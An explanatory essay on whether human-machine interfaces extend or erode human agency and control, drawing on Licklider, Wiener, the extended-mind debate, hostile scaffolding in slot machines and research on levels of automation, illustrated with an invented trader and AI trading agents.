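# Whether human-machine interfaces extend or erode human agency and control

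## What interfaces, agency and control are, and why their relation is disputed

A human-machine interface is the part of a machine through which a person receives information from it and acts on it, such as a screen, a control stick, an app or a chat window. Agency is a person's capacity to form their own aims and bring about results by acting on them. Control is the narrower ability to steer a process towards a chosen result, and to correct or stop it when it departs from that result. Researchers have disagreed since at least 1960 about whether interfaces add to people's agency and control or take away from them, and some of the disagreement is about what these words mean.

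Financial markets show both sides well. Suppose a trader at an investment fund has to buy 200,000 shares in one company at about £25 each, or £5 million in all. Her screen shows prices from several exchanges, the organised marketplaces where buyers and sellers trade. She can send an order (an instruction to buy or sell) with one keystroke, usually through a broker, a firm that carries out customers' orders. The seller may well be a market maker, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell the same share and asks slightly more than it pays. The spread is the gap between the best price for a buyer and the best price for a seller. If those prices are £25.01 and £24.99, the spread is 2 pence, and anyone who bought a share and immediately sold it would lose that much. Only so many shares are for sale at £25.01, so a single order for 200,000 would use them up and push the price higher. To avoid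 this, the trader may use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into smaller ones and sends them to the market over time.

Without machinery nobody could watch all those prices at once or commit £5 million by pressing a key. People who think that interfaces extend agency can cite this reach. Those who think that interfaces erode it can reply that the trader depends on the data feeds, the broker's software and the algorithm, none of which she can inspect. On 21 May 2025 the terminals that the data company Bloomberg supplies to banks and funds failed, and Reuters reported blank screens and no live prices. "We've been told not to trade," a London fund manager told the Financial Times, in a remark that The Washington Times (2025) repeated. Bloomberg Law's *Europe Debt Sales Proceed With Delays After Bloomberg Outage* (2025) reports that the UK gave bidders in a government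 debt auction an extra 90 minutes, that the European Union moved the deadline of a sale by an hour, and that both sales then found solid demand. The outage showed that traders depend on the terminals, though it apparently did little more to these two borrowers than delay their sales.

### Two papers from 1960

Both claims are older than the trading screen. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) argued for extension partly from a log of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of what he regarded as thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He proposed that people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses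 and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. As he admitted, a log he kept of only his own work is thin evidence, but the engineer Douglas Engelbart soon built a research programme on a similar hope, and philosophers of the "extended mind" later argued that some tools are literally part of the person who thinks with them.

Licklider's optimism about machines had limits. He wrote that in older systems the operator supplied the initiative and direction, and the machine extended an arm or an eye. In some newer ones, he wrote, engineers had automated whatever they could, and the remaining staff did what was left over, "there more to help than to be helped". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later made that leftover work a subject of study.

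Two months after Licklider's paper appeared, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may understand a machine's behaviour too late for their criticism to correct it. He accepted that they can perhaps always understand it eventually, but over a limited range of tasks machines act much faster than people do, so that understanding may come long after the task is over. Similarly, a driver who is able to brake can still hit a wall by reacting too slowly.

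Wiener also argued that people need to know when to change a machine's course, as well as being able to change it. He compared an operator without this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he receives no signal of his body's position. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He argued most of this by analogy, and his main piece of evidence was a draughts (checkers) program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

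Licklider was mostly describing gains before a decision, in the hours of searching and plotting, while Wiener was mostly describing the danger after a machine has started to act. Both can apply to the same trader. Her price screen saves her a morning of telephone calls, but her execution algorithm may have bought the next thousand shares before she has read the report of the last thousand.

### From tool to AI agent

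The scope for Wiener's problem depends on how much the machine does. A tool is anything a person uses to get something done, and its interface is the part the person sees and handles. Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as placing trades, with little or no human input at each step.

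We can describe the steps between these by who senses, who decides and who acts, a division that *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) traces to early work on levels of automation. The price screen automates most of the sensing, but the trader still decides what to buy and when. With an execution algorithm, she chooses the share, the total and perhaps a deadline, and the program chooses the timing and size of each small order. She might tell an AI agent only to keep a tenth of the fund in retail companies. It would then read the news, pick the shares and place the orders, leaving her to set the goal and possibly exercise a veto.

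*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that a more capable agent does not have to be more autonomous. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from the agent's capability. A program that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while an agent with a web browser and many other tools may have to ask before every step. The paper sorts agents by the role left to the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If this is right, a firm that installs a very capable agent and leaves its staff as observers has chosen that role for them and could have chosen a different one.

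### Five things people mean by "more agency"

Someone who says that an interface gives people more agency, or less, may be talking about what they can achieve, how far they steer it, how far they feel they steer it, what they can do unaided, or whether they can catch and stop errors. The feeling has its own name in psychology, the sense of agency. For the invented trader, handing the order to an execution algorithm might work out like this:

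| Question | Likely effect of using the algorithm |
|---|---|
| What can she achieve? | More: she can buy 200,000 shares and move the price less than one large order would. |
| How far does she steer it? | Less in detail: she keeps the share and the total and gives up the timing and size of each purchase. |
| How far does she feel she steers it? | Unclear: a display that updates with every purchase could keep the feeling strong. |
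| What can she do unaided? | No change at first, perhaps a decline after years without working an order by hand. |
| Can she catch and stop errors? | It depends on what the screen shows her and how fast a stop command takes effect. |

The answers vary independently, and in much of the dispute one side cites the first row while the other cites the last two.

A person can achieve a result without steering how it comes about, even when they have the last word. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), on conversations with AI assistants, argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control over the action that follows. The futurist Jamais Cascio described a related case in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a 2023 canvass of expert opinion. He expected that by 2035 people would commonly and wrongly believe they were in control,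 because they would choose freely from a menu that a system had already narrowed. He thought this would do little harm as long as they could still choose something that wasn't on the menu.

Feeling is the easiest of the five to mistake for the others. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. The most common experience was a stronger sense of being able to shape one's own life, which often persisted after serious failures. One participant, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. He laughed it off and became no more cautious. Another was delighted with his improved data analysis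 but worried when he noticed himself wanting to ask the chatbot to do a simple sum. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells such systems, but they acknowledge that the feeling may not lead to material gains or lasting ability. The study recruited heavy users and relied largely on their own accounts, so it cannot show whether anyone's skill declined.

Outages show what people can do without the machine. During a Bloomberg outage in April 2015, Fortune (2015) reported, a trader complained that colleagues who had never used the rival Reuters terminal found it confusing, while a banker went back to making deals by telephone and a team in Singapore switched to Reuters and kept working. When Microsoft's e-mail and messaging software failed in November 2026, dealers again managed by phone and fax. A sales trader quoted in The Business Times' *Microsoft outage sends traders back to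 phones and fax* said that something that normally takes a second took a few minutes. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that people worked more slowly more than that they had lost the ability to do the work.

In October 2026 a network fault caused intermittent gaps in the price data from all of Nasdaq's US share markets. *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted* (Biswas, 2026) notes that the fault hit both the primary and secondary feeds from the same site. Nasdaq told clients to switch to backup feeds from Chicago. A trader would notice a blank screen, but if her screen still shows plausible prices, she may need such a warning to know there is anything to correct, which is a modern form of Wiener's ataxia.

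### How loosely researchers have used the words

Researchers have mostly not distinguished these meanings. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett et al., 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI) published between 1990 and 2022. The reviewers searched one leading conference and four journals for "agency" and "autonomy" in abstracts and keywords, then coded how each paper used the words. Only 58 papers defined them explicitly. Another 47 implied a definition, and in 55 the meaning was unclear or inconsistent. Some researchers meant the momentary impression of having caused a beep by pressing a button, and others meant the ability of a person with dementia to run their own daily life.

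Of the papers in the collection, 80 dealt only with people's material ability to act or choose, 46 only with their experience of that ability, and 33 with both. People's sense of control can differ from the control they have. In two of the studies, a device moved people's muscles electrically before they could respond, and slightly delaying the stimulation made them feel more responsible for the movement, even though the device had still started it. Bennett and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this difference by giving people a feeling of agency to hide a real loss of choice.

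Whether people gain or lose agency can also depend on the period considered. Those who block their own access to distracting websites, for example, give up a choice this afternoon to pursue a goal for the year. None of the 161 papers tracked well-being, motivation or sense of self over the long term, although many cited such benefits as the reason to care about agency.

Bennett and colleagues call the two words "umbrella constructs". They would keep both, but ask authors to specify whether they mean causing things or living by one's own values, whether they mean experience or material fact, what time-scale they are considering, and whether independence from other people is central. This is sensible advice, but their scheme has no separate category for catching errors, and a search for the two words will miss studies of skill and oversight that use neither.

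Later work has not agreed on what the terms mean. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025) uses "agency" for intentionally starting something and "control" for the operational means of carrying it out. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports no consensus on what agency and autonomy mean in AI systems. Defining control only as the means of execution leaves out correction. A trader who can start an algorithm but cannot stop it would count as having control, though she would be in the same position as Wiener's factory owner.

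### Whose agency

The discussion so far has considered only the user's agency, but the trader's employer and the company that runs the platform also act through her screen, and the public has a stake in what they do. In May 2025, a fault at one private supplier forced governments to rearrange their borrowing, which matters to taxpayers even if they have never used the supplier's terminal.

These interests can conflict. Bennett and colleagues found 23 papers in which a user's autonomy brought benefits to others, such as employers or companies. In one, workers' freedom to schedule their own tasks came with stress, uncounted labour and skipped toilet breaks. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, told the Pew Research Center that however clever machines become, they will work for someone other than the user. In the same collection, the social-media researcher danah boyd asked who has power over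 whom. Both remarks give a reason to ask who chose an interface's settings, though neither is evidence about any particular interface.

Sometimes an interface is meant to restrict its user. Suppose the trader types 2,000,000 instead of 200,000, and her fund has set a limit, which she cannot override, that blocks any order above £10 million. She can do less than she could without the limit, but the fund keeps control of its money and other investors avoid a sudden jump in the price. The trader will probably be glad of the limit too, once she sees the extra zero. But it will also block her order on a day when she has a good reason to buy two million shares.

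## Deciding whether a tool is part of the person who acts

Some engineers, philosophers and sociologists hold that at least some tools are part of the person who uses them, much as her memory is. Most arguments about interfaces instead assume that a trader and her screen are separate. If the screen is part of the trader, her dependence on it is not in itself a loss of agency, just as depending on her own memory is not.

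### Engelbart's unit of improvement

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), written for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart argued that engineers should try to improve the combination of a person and the language, artifacts and methods that the person has learned to use. He called this the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language includes the concepts people use to divide up the world and the words for them, and methodology covers the procedures people use to organise their work.

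Engelbart broke the work of such a system into processes. A person can plan and word a short memo entirely in the head, and a typewriter has processes that print the ink, but most work combines human and machine processes. Writing the memo also takes what he called an executive capability, the planning, selecting and supervising that bring in each process at the right moment. He thought a small change in one process could spread to many others. For example, he imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied passages from old drafts into new ones. Its owner could begin by writing down ideas in any order, because rearranging them would take so little effort, and could then attempt more complicated arguments.

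In his one experiment, Engelbart fastened a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slower and less precise, and that hurried writing had to be larger. This shows that a clumsy tool impedes writing. He also hypothesised that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and so developed a different society, but the experiment did not test this.

Engelbart accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification", but he attributed the greater intelligence to the whole system and denied that anyone's native intelligence would rise. He assumed that the person would still make the key decision, using an understanding that the system's earlier work had built up. Much of his optimism depends on this assumption. When the trader hands her £5 million order to an execution algorithm, the program takes over the timing and sizing of each purchase, which is executive work.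 The system as a whole may well buy the shares more cheaply, but she may understand the market no better than before, and the price she paid would not show whether she did.

### The extended mind

Engelbart saw a pencil as part of a system that included a person. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the stronger claim that such a tool can be part of the person's mind.

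Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to help them work out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They expect readers to accept the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull. Whether that difference matters is the very point in dispute. They conclude that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts as thinking when it happens elsewhere. Philosophers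 call this the parity principle.

Their longer argument is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Stored information counts as a belief because of the part it plays in guiding what someone does.
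2. Inga's memory of the address plays that part, and she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same part for him.
4. The remaining differences between Inga and Otto are too shallow to matter.
5. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers spend most of their effort on the fourth step. They answer the objection that someone might steal Otto's notebook by pointing out that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, and the objection that he cannot read it in the dark by pointing out that she cannot consult her memory while asleep. Another objection is that Otto has to look at a page, whereas Inga simply recalls. Clark and Chalmers reply that calling this perception already assumes the notebook is outside him. An opponent can also reject the first step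 and insist that "belief" means something in the head. They do not try to settle the word's ordinary meaning, but argue that their wider use of it gives simpler explanations of what people do.

Few tools meet the conditions as easily as Otto's notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information without difficulty, and he accepts what he finds automatically. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there. Clark and Chalmers treat the first three conditions as crucial and the fourth as arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever endorsing them. Tools can meet these conditions to different degrees. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of them, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Smartphones have presumably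 made such people more common.

"The Extended Mind" concludes by extending its argument from the mind to the self. It argues that beliefs are part of who a person is, even when the person isn't thinking about them. If some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, then Otto himself is a combination of body and notebook, and interfering with the notebook might be as serious as interfering with him.

This argument is a weaker defence of interfaces than it seems. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part lowers the whole system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. A critic would cite the same drop as evidence that the person had lost a skill. Deciding between these readings requires knowing what the person could do before having the tool. The condition that the person accept the tool's information automatically also resembles automation bias, the tendency to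 accept a machine's output without enough checking. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and walks to the wrong street because he trusts his notebook completely.

### Whether connection is enough

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a causal connection to a thinker does not make a tool part of the thinking. A mathematician's pencil is in constant contact with her while she does a sum, but it does not follow that the pencil does arithmetic. They add that thoughts, unlike marks on paper, have meaning without anyone interpreting them. On this account, Otto forms the belief only when he reads the marks in his notebook.

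Clark replies that a single neuron does not do arithmetic either, yet nobody concludes that neurons have no part in it. He thinks we should ask whether the pencil plays the right role in a larger system that thinks. He also argues that a thinking system can include parts whose meaning depends on interpretation, as long as it has others whose meaning does not. The reply about neurons answers the objection about the pencil fairly well. The reply about meaning is weaker, because a critic can accept it and still deny that a written mark is ever a belief.

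*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of "embedded" cognition, unlike extended-mind theorists, deny that any part of a person's surroundings is literally part of the mind. This disagreement matters little when judging an interface, because Otto gets lost without his notebook on either view. It matters more when judging someone who tampers with the notebook, who has damaged Otto's property if the embedded view is right, but has in some sense injured Otto if the extended view is right.

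### Traders as arrangements of people and devices

Sociologists of finance reached a similar view. The French sociologist Michel Callon holds that an economic actor consists of human bodies together with tools, equipment and algorithms. He calls this arrangement an *agencement*, a French word for fixtures and fittings that also plays on the word for agency. In his view, people are not calculating traders by nature but become so through the equipment they use and the surroundings they act in.

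Hardie and MacKenzie (2006), in *Assembling an Economic Actor*, applied this idea to a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy or expert clients. They observed four days of trading in January 2005 at a London fund with a staff of five, which dealt in the government bonds of countries such as Turkey, Lebanon and the Philippines. The desks formed a rectangle so that everyone faced inwards, and the trader had four screens in front of him. Printouts of most of the e-mails he sent and received in those days filled eight lever-arch files. Hardie and MacKenzie found that some of the thinking behind the fund's trades took place at distant sites. They call the study a pilot, and four days at one fund is a small sample. Their claim that the actor is the whole arrangement is more a way of describing the fund than a hypothesis that a longer visit could refute.

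For *Tools of the Trade*, Beunza and Stark (2004) made 60 half-day visits over more than two years to an international bank's trading room on Wall Street. They found that people and instruments shared the work of calculation. But they argue that when every competitor has the same data and formulas, profit depends on interpreting them well, and that the bank achieved this partly by seating traders with different methods near one another.

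Devices can also influence what people want. In *Socio-technical agency in financial markets* (2006), the sociologist Alex Preda studied the stock ticker, a telegraph machine that printed share prices on a strip of paper and was the first technology custom-made for financial markets. He argues that it gave traders new structures of time and ways to picture them, provided a language and tools for interpreting prices, and set boundaries on access to the data. Wanting to profit from the next ten minutes of a share's price would have made little sense without such a machine. Since agency includes forming one's own aims, the ticker's effect on agency went beyond helping people do what they already wanted.

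Trading screens had a comparable effect on foreign exchange. Until Reuters launched its Monitor system in 1973, currency dealers spent much of their time telephoning banks to find out prices. In *Traders' Engagement with Markets*, Knorr Cetina and Bruegger studied dealers at a Swiss bank and found that they related to the market on the screen as a single external being, sometimes an adversary, which preoccupied them even at weekends. Otto does not treat his notebook this way. The screen might still be part of the trader, as spectacles might be, but the market she sees on it is outside her.

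These studies mostly concern groups. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes two questions. The extended mind question is whether a resource belongs to one individual's thinking, and the "distributed cognition" question is how people and artifacts coordinate their work. A five-person fund can follow bond markets on several continents without any one person steering much of what it does.

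Callon (2008), in *Economic markets and the rise of interactive agencements*, draws a more useful contrast between "prosthetic" and "habilitated" agency. In the prosthetic kind, a device makes up for what a person lacks so that they fit a set role. In the habilitated kind, somebody changes the surroundings so that the person can pursue their own aims. Suppose a new recruit at a fund is slow at arithmetic. The fund could give her a screen that calculates each order and prompts her through the standard procedure, which would make her a competent order clerk. Or it could give her the price data, a program for testing her ideas and permission to act on the good ones. Both would let her do more, but the prompts would do little to help her form her own aims. The contrast is hard to apply strictly because, as in the ticker example, surroundings also affect which aims people form.

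### Hostile scaffolding

A set role need not harm the person who fills it, but some tools do harm their users. Philosophers use "scaffolding" for external structures that support thinking, such as a wall planner. Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, define it neutrally, as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task. They call it benign if it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests and serves someone else's. If a bad calendar wastes its owner's time and a competitor gains, the calendar is hostile only if the competitor had some influence over its design or presence, for example by recommending it in the hope that it would waste the owner's time.

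Their main example is the slot machine. On early mechanical machines, a player could get a fair idea of the odds by watching the reels. In the 1980s the inventor Inge Telnaes patented "virtual reel mapping", in which a random number generator determines the result and the reels only display it. In an invented example, each of three reels shows ten positions, one of them the jackpot symbol. A player would reasonably put the chance of three jackpot symbols at 1 in 10 × 10 × 10, or 1 in 1,000. But if the generator draws from 50 numbers for each reel, and only one of the 50 corresponds to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in 125,000. Designers can also assign many of the losing numbers to the blanks on either side of that symbol, so that near misses come up misleadingly often. The player relies on the reels for part of her reasoning, as Otto relies on his notebook for memory, and the casino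 profits from her error.

Other features influence the player's feelings. Some machines let players stop the reels themselves. This did not affect the result, but players who used the feature seemed to feel that it did, and they played for considerably longer. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system to estimate how much each customer could lose before wanting to leave, and to send over an employee with vouchers shortly before that point. Customers disliked the interruption, and casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as adding credits directly to the machine. Timms and Spurrett accept that people may gamble for fun and expect to lose. Their charge of hostility is about the repeated decision whether to stop, where the player's interests differ from the casino's.

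The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that hostile scaffolding is a serious problem. He argues that sharing a resource helps keep it reliable, and that exploiting people this way would probably cost more than it earned. The first argument is plausible for street signs and published share prices, because so many people would notice errors. It is weaker for a display that one company controls and each customer sees alone. This could include a trading app whose broker earns more when its customers trade more. Casinos have also earned a growing share of their revenue from gambling machines, which suggests that exploitation can be profitable.

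One can accept both that hostile scaffolding exists and that the mind extends beyond the body. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), in their *Introduction* to a collection on such harms, write that all its contributors think artifacts and other outside structures make significant positive contributions to people's mental lives. Timms and Spurrett take no position on where the mind ends, and their argument does not need one, since a slot machine can exploit a player whether or not it is part of her.

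### A notebook, a trading screen and an AI agent

Otto's notebook contains what he wrote in it, whereas generative AI produces new text or images on request, which its user has never seen, let alone endorsed. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that the idea of extension does not fully describe drawing or writing with such a system, and coins "midtended" for something between intending and extending. The risks it discusses include loss of authenticity and the atrophy of creative skill. Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 article on generative AI. According to New Scientist, he regards extension as neither good nor bad in itself, but is concerned that people who extend their minds through online services become vulnerable if those services fail.

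Clark and Chalmers's four conditions give different results for the notebook, the trader's price screen and an AI agent that trades for her:

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Price screen | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user consults it whenever it is relevant | Yes | Yes, during trading hours | Not necessarily: it can trade before she asks it anything |
| The information is easy to get at | Yes | Yes, except in an outage | Only what it reports, perhaps after the trade |
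| The user accepts the information automatically | Yes | Usually, for prices | Possibly, at her own risk |
| The user endorsed the information in the past | Yes, when he wrote it down | Not for live prices | She endorsed the goal, but not each trade |

The price screen meets the first three conditions well enough for an extended-mind theorist to count it as part of the trader while she works. The AI agent meets them less well. The fund could improve this by having the agent report every trade immediately, but the agent would still differ from Otto's notebook, because the conditions concern information that guides a person's own actions. Otto reads the address and then walks there. If the trader tells an AI agent to keep a tenth of the fund in retail companies, the agent picks the shares and places the orders, and she may have nothing left to do but read what it bought.

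Engelbart or Callon could still count the trader and the AI agent as a single system that acts, but that doesn't mean she directs it. Clark has tended to assume that the person would stay at the centre. In a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, he wrote that the organism remains the core of the extended system and, for now, its most active part. That paper challenges the assumption and proposes "human-extended machine cognition", in which people contribute to a machine's processing. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* presents this as a possible way to build intelligent systems, because people and machines have complementary strengths.

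The parity principle gives no reason to put the person at the centre. If a device that does part of someone's thinking is part of her mind, then a person who does part of a machine's thinking, supposing that machines think, is part of the machine. Suppose the trader must approve each of the AI agent's purchases, and she presses "yes" forty times an hour. The agent requests her approval every time, she answers at once, and it accepts her answer automatically. She meets the first three conditions for being part of the agent, although she may not know why it is buying.

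## Dividing the work between person and machine

Suppose a trader presses "yes" forty times an hour to answer an AI agent's requests. Whether she still directs anything depends on what the agent did before it asked her. Dividing the work into sensing, deciding and acting is too coarse to describe what the agent did, because it leaves out the work of turning information into a judgement.

### Four stages, and levels within each

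*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. In a hospital, a monitor can draw attention to an abnormal heartbeat, software can combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, another program can recommend a treatment, and a pump can deliver the drug. A hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to a doctor, or do the reverse.

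The trader's £5 million purchase might pass through the stages like this:

| Stage | With less automation | With more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The screen shows every exchange's prices and highlights the best. | The screen hides the prices that a program ranks as unimportant. |
| Analysing it | A chart shows how the price has moved today. | A program combines prices, volumes and news into one forecast of what the order will cost. |
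| Choosing | A program lists several ways of buying the shares. | A program picks one and goes ahead unless she objects within 30 seconds. |
| Acting | She types each order and sends it. | An execution algorithm splits the order and sends the pieces. |

If an interface highlights some prices but leaves the others visible, the user can still notice a bad ranking. If it hides the others, she cannot tell what she is missing.

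For the choosing stage, engineers often use a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them down, or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. At level 7 it informs the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

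The trader who approves each purchase has less control than level 5 suggests if the agent has also gathered and analysed all the information, because she then has little basis for refusing. A single number for how automated her work is would hide this, and it can be impossible to assign one. Automation clearly increases when the level rises at the same stage or when a later stage is automated too. But nobody has a good way to rank a system that analyses everything and leaves her to act against one that analyses nothing but submits her orders automatically.

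Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation by their effects on people, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Designers would first consider situation awareness (knowing what a process is doing, what that implies and what is likely to happen next), mental workload, complacency and loss of skill. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

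### Why the leftover work gets harder

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about continuous-process industrial plants, that handing some stages to a machine can make the remaining ones harder. Designers who consider the operator unreliable leave people with the kind of leftover work Licklider had described, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

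Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators do not practice while watching it. An experienced operator can smoothly move a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Timing deteriorates without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. Operators who only watch also know less about the current state of the plant. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in a hurry cannot do that. People mostly take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had little practice.

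Monitoring a machine is also difficult. According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Wiener's problem of speed also applies. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can judge only whether its results look acceptable. The trader, likewise, can see that her execution algorithm's average price looks reasonable, but not whether each of its several hundred purchases was well timed.

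The paper suggests that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. It also recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even when this is less efficient. The most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

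Much of this is reasoning supported by scattered studies, and it applies only when a person has to deal with the failure. Where stopping a process is cheap and simple, Bainbridge recommends stopping it automatically, which removes most of the problem, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A share order falls between these cases because the trader can cancel it but may be left with only 90,000 of the 200,000 shares she wanted while the price moves away from her.

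*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument from automation to training, procedures and design. It argues that safety specialists treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in control rooms, where managers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

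### People out of the loop

People can find it hard to resume control after a period of watching a machine work, a difficulty psychologists call the "out-of-the-loop" problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation, did some or all of the deciding. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. The problem was less severe with intermediate levels of automation, which left people part of the decision, than with full automation.

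Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Bainbridge's argument was about a gradual loss of skill instead. A laboratory experiment is too short for people to forget much, so more practice might not be enough to prevent the problem.

Later experiments gave mixed results, and in 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of them. Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch's team used rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked the results as well, and calculated how closely the two orders matched. The measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern. The averages were:

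| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it stopped working. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of these numbers measures the size of an effect, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34 per cent.

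The results behind these averages also varied. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported one of the gains, but it also found that people reported a higher workload as automation increased.

Onnasch's team found the trade-off most pronounced when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They inferred that people who choose actions themselves stay aware enough to take over. For the trader, this would favour a program that forecasts the cost of several plans over one that picks a plan for her. But the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because, judging by the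 results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The participants were also students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

### Does the trade-off appear in real work?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, examined whether the lumberjack model, which predicts that people handle failures worse as automation increases, holds for professionals. In a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, expert operators tested a pressure relief system either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness on the researchers' measure. The researchers concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

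Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation) that the experiment was not a fair test. They point out that a valve in the plant failed while the computerised procedures kept working, and a working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. The experimenters measured awareness by asking which readings were important, which a knowledgeable operator could answer without knowing whether the valve was open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, and no measure of normal performance to compare with performance during failures. The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off.

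The point about the valve seems to defeat the claim that the model has been refuted. But it doesn't make the earlier student experiments more realistic, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect carries over to complex workplaces. The two sides may also need to agree on what counts as a failure. Engineers care about both broken valves and broken software, so an aid that makes crews better at handling the first and worse at handling the second could still be worth having.

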